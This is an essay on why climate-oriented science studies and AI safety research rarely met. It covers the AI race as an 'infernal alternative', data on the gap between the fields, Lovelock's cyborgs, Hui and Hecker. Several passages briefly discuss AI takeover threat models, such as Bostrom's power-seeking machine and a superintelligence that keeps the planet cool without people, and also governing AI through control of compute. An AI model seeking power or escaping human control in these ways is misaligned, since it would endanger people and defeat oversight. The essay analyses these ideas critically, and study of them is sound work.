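Companies and governments most often justify continuing to build AI by saying that if they stopped, somebody less careful would build it instead. This resembles what Stengers and Pignarre call "infernal alternatives". Applying the term to the AI race is an interpretation, since they weren't writing about AI companies and neither Amodei nor the critics quoted here use it.

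Stengers and Pignarre ask who made the threat convincing, and the AI companies did much to make it so. According to thezvi, Amodei admits that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also set an example of good practice, and this encourages other companies to race. Anthropic then cited its competitors when it weakened its promise to pause. Each company can truthfully say that the others won't stop, partly because the others say the same about it.

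Some Google and OpenAI staff recognised the pattern in another dispute. In February they wrote an open letter about military uses of AI, after Anthropic had refused terms that the Department of War wanted. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their complaint that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They added that this could work only while the companies didn't know where the others stood. The staff therefore told one another their positions, much as Pignarre and Stengers would have advised.

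A race can be real even if nobody started it deliberately. Two AI companies may both prefer to slow down together, but each may carry on because it can't be sure the other will slow down. If Anthropic alone stopped development for a year, its customers would go elsewhere, and a less careful company might take the lead. States face the same problem. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them.

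The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides, because the Americans were wrong about which rival was close to building one but right that somebody else would. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Germany was nowhere near it, and as Bostrom notes, the scientists kept working after Germany's defeat. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with help from spies, and would have built one without them a year or two later.

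The strength of the excuse depends on who offers it. An engineer who resigns changes little, and one company that pauses changes only somewhat more. The American government is much better placed to slow development. Alberto argues that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to cost the West its lead. If that is right, the government could slow both companies at once and the West would still be ahead. It would then have to decide how much of the lead it could safely give up.

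Amodei wants to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. This makes sense if the race is real, but it makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to keep China out of the global governance of AI. Latour thought people should name their enemies before negotiating with them, and Amodei has done so. But he is asking China to trust an arrangement designed to keep it behind.

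The signatories of the July letter were trying to change the choice that companies face. If inspectors could verify that everyone had slowed down, a company could stop without handing the lead to a rival, and "others will build it" would no longer be a reason to continue. People who repeat the phrase while helping to build such tools are probably describing a real problem. The phrase is much closer to an infernal alternative when it comes from a president who could slow the two leading companies but has declined to.

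## Why climate-oriented science studies and AI safety rarely met

Climate-oriented science studies scholars and AI safety researchers were writing about technology and disaster in the same years, and sometimes in the same cities. AI safety researchers could have used the idea of the infernal alternative years ago, because it closely fits the race they worry about. They could also have used Latour's account of why people hear a warning and carry on, but hardly any of them used either. Latour mentioned AI in only half a sentence of his essay on the seven planets.

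### How far apart they were

Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers in AI safety and scholars of science and technology studies (STS) who write about climate cite each other or write together. The closest count is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which measured the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that studies harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance. AI ethics borrows from STS, so its researchers are the most likely to have brought ideas from STS into AI safety.

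One study of AI safety and AI ethics research searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning and language processing, held between 2020 and 2025. It searched for 216 keywords from the two fields and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. It then mapped the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. Of their collaborations, 83.1 per cent stayed inside one field. Moving from co-author to co-author, a safety researcher could reach on average 16.9 per cent of the ethics researchers within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random.

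The gap between the fields is real, but Roytburg and Miller overstate it. They stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. With random labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration arises because a few people co-author a great many papers. Also, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields.

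The count also leaves out books and journals, where Latour, Stengers and most of their colleagues published, so it doesn't measure how far climate-oriented STS was from AI safety. But AI ethics and safety researchers study the same systems and go to the same conferences. Scholars of climate politics mostly do neither, so they were probably no closer to AI safety than the ethics researchers were.

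Hecker's (2018) doctoral thesis in politics at Cambridge, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, offers more direct evidence. Hecker looked for discussion of existential-risk research outside the field and found two passing references in political science, both by scholars considering what the Anthropocene meant for the study of international relations. Most other humanities and social sciences had also ignored the field, which Hecker calls "curiously isolated". This was one reader's survey, and it stops in 2018, before most people had heard of AI safety.

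Existential-risk researchers were just as isolated in what they read. They took methods from law, economics, astrophysics and synthetic biology, but little from history or political theory. Some believed they were almost alone in studying existential risks. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in 2017 that only "a small community of serious thinkers" had addressed them.

### Lovelock and the cyborgs

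James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, worked on both subjects. In *Novacene*, published in 2019, the year he turned 100, he welcomed the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. The manuscript baffled his publisher, who gave it to Bryan Appleyard to shorten and clarify.

Lovelock expected AI systems to think thousands of times faster than people, fast enough to digest the past 12,000 years of human thought within minutes. He called these future beings cyborgs and believed they would arise by natural selection, as electronic life growing out of organic life. They would find people as slow as people find plants. But he thought heat would threaten them as much as it threatens people, and because the sun is slowly getting hotter, they would have to keep the Earth cool. He thought the best way to do that would be to preserve Gaia, including people. He dated the start of the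 Anthropocene to Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 and expected the age that followed, the Novacene, to last perhaps a century.

Existential-risk researchers would agree with more of this than Latour or Stengers would. Lovelock thought human self-awareness was probably unique in the universe, and he hoped the cyborgs would save it. Bostrom, too, cares most about whether intelligence that began on Earth survives.

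Lovelock's optimism assumes that an intelligent machine that needed a cool planet would also keep people on it, a step AI safety researchers would reject. Both he and they ask what such a machine would need whatever its goals. He answers that it would need a cool planet, while they answer that it would need resources and freedom from interference. But a machine could keep the planet cool without keeping people on it. It might use reflecting particles, or decide that forests and plankton were useful and that eight billion people burning fuel were not. Computer chips also work at temperatures that would kill a person, so the climate that suits machines might not suit people. In Daisyworld, the daisies keep their planet at a temperature that suits daisies, whether or not it suits anything else.

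Latour admired Lovelock's Gaia, and Appleyard quotes him calling it "the greatest discovery of this period". Both men thought that moving to Mars was a fantasy. When Elon Musk said he wanted to die on Mars, just not on impact, Lovelock replied that conditions there might make death on impact preferable. But Lovelock, who had built instruments all his life, trusted engineers to deal with global warming far more than Latour did.

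### Hui on the end times

Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong, is one of the few writers to mention the two fears together. Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, says that "climate collapse and robot revolt" both evoke the end times. He published the essay in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out.

Hui thinks that people who treat AI as the end of an old story don't look at what is new about the machines. He draws on a similar objection from a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that modern theories of history, in which events move towards a goal, were a secular form of the Christian expectation of the last days. In the 1960s Hans Blumenberg objected that this left nothing original about the modern age.

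For Hui, these machines are new because they correct themselves. A mechanical watch works by a chain of causes, and if one gear fails the whole watch stops. Since the 1940s, when Norbert Wiener and others founded cybernetics, the science of feedback, engineers have built machines that adjust their actions based on the results of earlier ones. Hui thinks many critics of AI still treat it as if it worked like the watch. His example is the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room answering messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word.

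Hui wants people to treat machines as prostheses that extend what their users can do, and to stop imagining them as rivals. Three months after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the strongest models, he proposed suspending the stereotype of the humanlike machine instead.

Hui's criticism doesn't address the argument that worries AI safety researchers, which doesn't require a humanlike machine. Bostrom's imaginary calculator uses up the solar system without feeling envy. Hui calls the Singularity a myth, and a harmful one when people present it as near, but he doesn't discuss the argument that humans could lose control of AI. He also compares AI with trains, cars and aeroplanes, which he says frightened people at first, though few now fear that these machines will slip out of our control. The comparison is a poor fit for an essay that makes climate change the top priority,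 because cars contribute to climate change.

He is more persuasive on self-fulfilling prophecies. The technology industry keeps announcing that one job or another will disappear, and people plan their lives accordingly. Kulveit and colleagues later described much the same loop in job training.

Hui and Latour both drew on accounts of secularised Christianity but reached opposite conclusions. Latour wanted people to live in the time of the end again, and Hui wants to free them from that way of thinking. A safety researcher who had read both would have found no agreement in this tradition on whether talk of the end helps.

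### Hecker on Heidegger, Arendt and Anders

Hecker's thesis is a much longer engagement with existential-risk research. Between 2014 and 2018 Hecker attended talks, workshops and conferences on the subject in Cambridge, Oxford and Parliament, and compared the field's ideas with those of three German-born thinkers who wrote after the Second World War.

Martin Heidegger saw modern technology as a way of looking at the world in which everything, including people, becomes material to order and use. Hecker finds this outlook among existential-risk researchers, who picture the future as an obstacle course and let technology define which futures are possible. Heidegger thought even the wish to secure humanity's survival expressed the will to master everything.

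Hecker admits that if every action taken in a technological spirit makes the danger worse, as Heidegger's criticism implies, nobody can do anything about a bomb or a pandemic. Heidegger also took little interest in extinction. So Hecker turns to two of Heidegger's students, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who kept much of the criticism but wanted people to survive. They argue that people's power to act has outgrown their power to understand and imagine what they are doing. Someone can know how many warheads exist and still be unable to picture what using them would do. Dupuy makes a very similar complaint, that people don't believe what they know.

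The thesis's sharpest criticism is that existential-risk researchers want to save humanity with reasoning that can't account for what humanity is. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom, whose definitions allow for machines replacing people, but it is weaker against someone who just doesn't want the eight billion people now alive to be killed.

Anders's work could have connected the two literatures. Latour took an epigraph from him for the Gaia lectures, and Hecker uses him to explain existential risk. But several of his books had no English translation, and Hecker had to translate passages from the German.

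### One building in Cambridge

Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. It opened at Cambridge in 2013, according to Hecker, and for years it belonged to the university's research centre for the humanities and social sciences. AI researchers and climate researchers worked in the same building.

Some researchers on climate risk and AI worked together at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Luke Kemp, who led the paper *Climate Endgame*, and Shahar Avin, who works on AI, were both researchers there. In 2021 they joined S. J. Beard and others in a paper on how climate change contributes to global catastrophic risk. Partha Dasgupta, an economist known for his work on the environment, sat on the centre's management committee.

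This put AI safety researchers in contact with climate researchers, but hardly with Latour's kind. The climate researchers in the building studied collapse, food supply and risk, and they wanted to assess dangers as their colleagues did. Cambridge also has a large department of history and philosophy of science, so a scholar of Latour could easily have visited.

### Timing, translation and distance

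Latour died on 9 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, so he wrote nothing about chatbots. But he had twenty years to notice Bostrom's paper and eight to notice *Superintelligence*. He also knew something about AI. In 1995 he and the sociologist Geneviève Teil published an article on a "Hume machine", a program that would find structure in texts from the associations between words.

Other STS scholars had started even earlier. In the 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked for Xerox in Palo Alto, watched people struggle with a photocopier that was supposed to guide them intelligently. The sociologist Harry Collins wrote a book on expert systems, programs meant to replace specialists. Both found that the machines depended on people quietly making up for their limits. STS scholars learned from this early work that the machines did less than their makers claimed.

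Stengers's book appeared in English six years after the French original, and Dupuy's *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* took about twenty. But Latour gave his Edinburgh lectures on Gaia in English, and Dupuy taught for many years at Stanford, in Silicon Valley. His history of cybernetics came out in English in 2000. Dupuy was unusually well placed to introduce French thinking about catastrophe to people who worried about machines, but this did little to bring the two fields together.

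Physical distance is an even weaker explanation. When Latour spoke in Sausalito in June 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was in Berkeley, about twelve miles away across the bay. The Breakthrough Institute, which had invited him, is based in Oakland, next to Berkeley. Kallis and Bliss write that ecomodernism grew up in the Bay Area of the 2000s, amid excitement about new technology companies, and that its founders wanted a story that "excites the high-tech creative class". A reviewer in *Wired* thought *Break Through* might be the best thing to happen to environmentalism since *Silent Spring*. The ecomodernists and the AI safety organisations were appealing to some of the same people.

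### Money and institutions

They had different backers, though. Hecker lists Tallinn, Musk, Bill Gates, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among the supporters of existential-risk research, and finds nearly all its institutes in Britain and the United States. Kallis and Bliss trace the Breakthrough Institute's early money to George Soros and a foundation set up by a processed-food magnate, and later money to Rachel Pritzker, whose family fortune comes from the Hyatt hotels. Latour and Stengers were paid by universities in Paris and Brussels. These people had no journal they all needed to read or committee they all had to sit on.

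The existential-risk centre at Cambridge is the best evidence that institutions affect whether the two fields meet. AI and climate researchers employed there wrote papers together within a few years, and Hecker's thesis drew its material from the centre's open seminars. But this is only one case, and people who take a job at such a centre probably already want to discuss several risks.

Separate institutions also can't explain why people in each group didn't read the other's books, which anyone could buy. *Superintelligence*, for example, was a bestseller. Each group had reasons to think it could safely ignore the other.

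### Reasons not to read

Many AI safety researchers ranked climate change low as a cause of extinction, or left it to the many people already working on it. Those are reasons not to do more climate modelling, but Latour and Stengers were asking why warnings fail to change what people do. Anyone trying to warn the world about AI has the same problem. Because Latour and Stengers's books were presented as being about climate, people who might have used them treated them as books about another risk.

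The ranking also can't explain why STS neglected AI safety, since STS scholars weren't bound by it. They seem to have neglected it mainly because they often read bold technical claims as promotion. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a hostile example, Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, traces talk of superintelligence to science fiction, religious longing, charlatanism and the interests of the technology industry. Like Cremer and Kemp, on whom he draws, he complains that the field focuses on AI over dangers for which there is far more evidence.

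Some of this criticism is deserved. But Grba repeats Pinker's mistake in objecting that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its "ultimate purpose". Bostrom's machine would seek power only as a means to its goal. Grba also says Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would arise, although *Superintelligence* has a chapter on possible routes to it. Readers who have already decided that a text is advertising may not follow its argument closely.

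In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of academic literature, found 233 records on AI and existential risk, and read the 81 papers that passed their checks. Almost none mentioned what AI needs to exist, such as chips, server farms, investment and a favourable political climate. The researchers see the probabilities in these papers partly as a way of sounding authoritative. One paper, for example, estimated that a certain kind of AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent.

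The complaint that writing about AI risk leaves out chips and server farms is a good one, but the sample may exaggerate the omission. Bareis and colleagues read only peer-reviewed papers in English, although they note that most writing about AI risk appears in blogs, books and commentaries. AI safety researchers who publish there discuss chips and computing power constantly, because their forecasts depend on them.

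STS scholars also tend to apply a double standard to warnings from researchers. Oil companies have long accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win grants, and Latour and Stengers defended the scientists. But when AI researchers raise an alarm, STS scholars tend to ask who profits from it. This difference has a reasonable basis, because climate scientists have no product to sell, while many of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who sell it. But some come from academics, and from people who gave up well-paid jobs to speak. Asking who profits from a warning is a good way to decide how carefully to check it, but a company that exaggerates its product's powers could still build something dangerous.

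Different attitudes to probability don't seem to explain why the two fields rarely met, even though Ord gives odds and Latour and Stengers don't. Climate economists have used probabilities for decades, but apart from a few such as Dasgupta, they took little interest in existential risk from AI. Katzenstein distrusts probabilities and still writes about global warming and AI together.

A difference that is harder to resolve is over the purpose of knowledge. According to Hecker, existential-risk researchers describe their work as practical because they want governments and companies to act on their findings. History and political theory are "largely reflective", and Heidegger, Arendt and Anders were mostly trying to understand what it means that people can now end their own history.

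Latour and Stengers also wanted their work used. Students acted out Latour's ideas in a mock climate conference, and Stengers joined campaigners. But they had different users in mind from existential-risk writers. A ranked list of dangers helps people who allocate money or authority, such as donors and ministers, while Stengers writes for people who have to live with those decisions. Her book offers no recommendation that a safety researcher could have put in a report, and Ord's table of odds doesn't name the companies responsible, which she would have looked for. The two groups might have had little use for each other's work even if they had shared a building.

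### Since 2025

STS scholars have started to study AI safety. Oldenburg and Papyshev use Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard's idea of the "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared public vision of the future that people expect science and technology to bring. They compare three texts by asking what future each describes, who wins and loses, what part technology plays, and how much people can still choose. In their account, climate change appears as a problem that enthusiasts promise AI will solve. They do not include a fourth camp for people who object to AI because of its effects on the planet.

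Bareis and colleagues do want any scenario about AI to include the costs of climate change among its starting conditions. But these studies treat AI safety as a set of stories, and a safety researcher might feel about them as Guillemin's biologists felt about the visiting Latour. In the other direction, Kasirzadeh used greenhouse gases as a comparison, and Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist, proposed planet-centred AI. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conferences with mixed review panels. Cambridge's example suggests that would help, but they have AI ethics in mind, and nobody seems to be proposing the same for climate.

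Disputes over data centres could bring the two movements together. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected their use to more than double by 2030, mostly because of AI. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, in the Arizona desert, voted unanimously against a large data centre after residents objected to the water and power it would use. That December more than 200 environmental groups asked Congress to halt construction of new data centres nationwide.

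Residents ask who will profit from a data centre, who will pay for the new power lines, and who will measure its water use once it is running. Stengers would recognise these questions from the dispute over GM crops.

Some AI safety researchers care about the same data centres for their own reasons. In 2024 a group that included Haydn Belfield, of the Cambridge centre, argued that governments could control advanced AI through computing power, because the chips come from very few suppliers and the sites are too big to hide. The size and electricity use that neighbours object to would also help inspectors.

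Climate campaigners and AI safety advocates would agree only about some data centres. Climate campaigners could accept a centre that ran on solar power and recycled its water, even if it trained a very dangerous model. AI safety advocates would have no interest in a centre that burned gas to store photographs, though it would be bad for the climate. If Tucson refuses a data centre, it protects its water, but the company can build in another state and train an equally capable model there. A national halt would affect both problems, though Amodei and others who want to stay ahead of China would answer that somebody else would then build the centres.

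Campaigners against nuclear weapons formed a similar alliance in the 1950s. Some feared nuclear war, and others feared the radioactive strontium that bomb tests were putting into children's milk. Together they helped to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space. Fallout dropped sharply, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing new warheads underground for decades. An agreement on clean electricity for data centres could similarly leave climate campaigners largely satisfied and AI safety researchers no better off.
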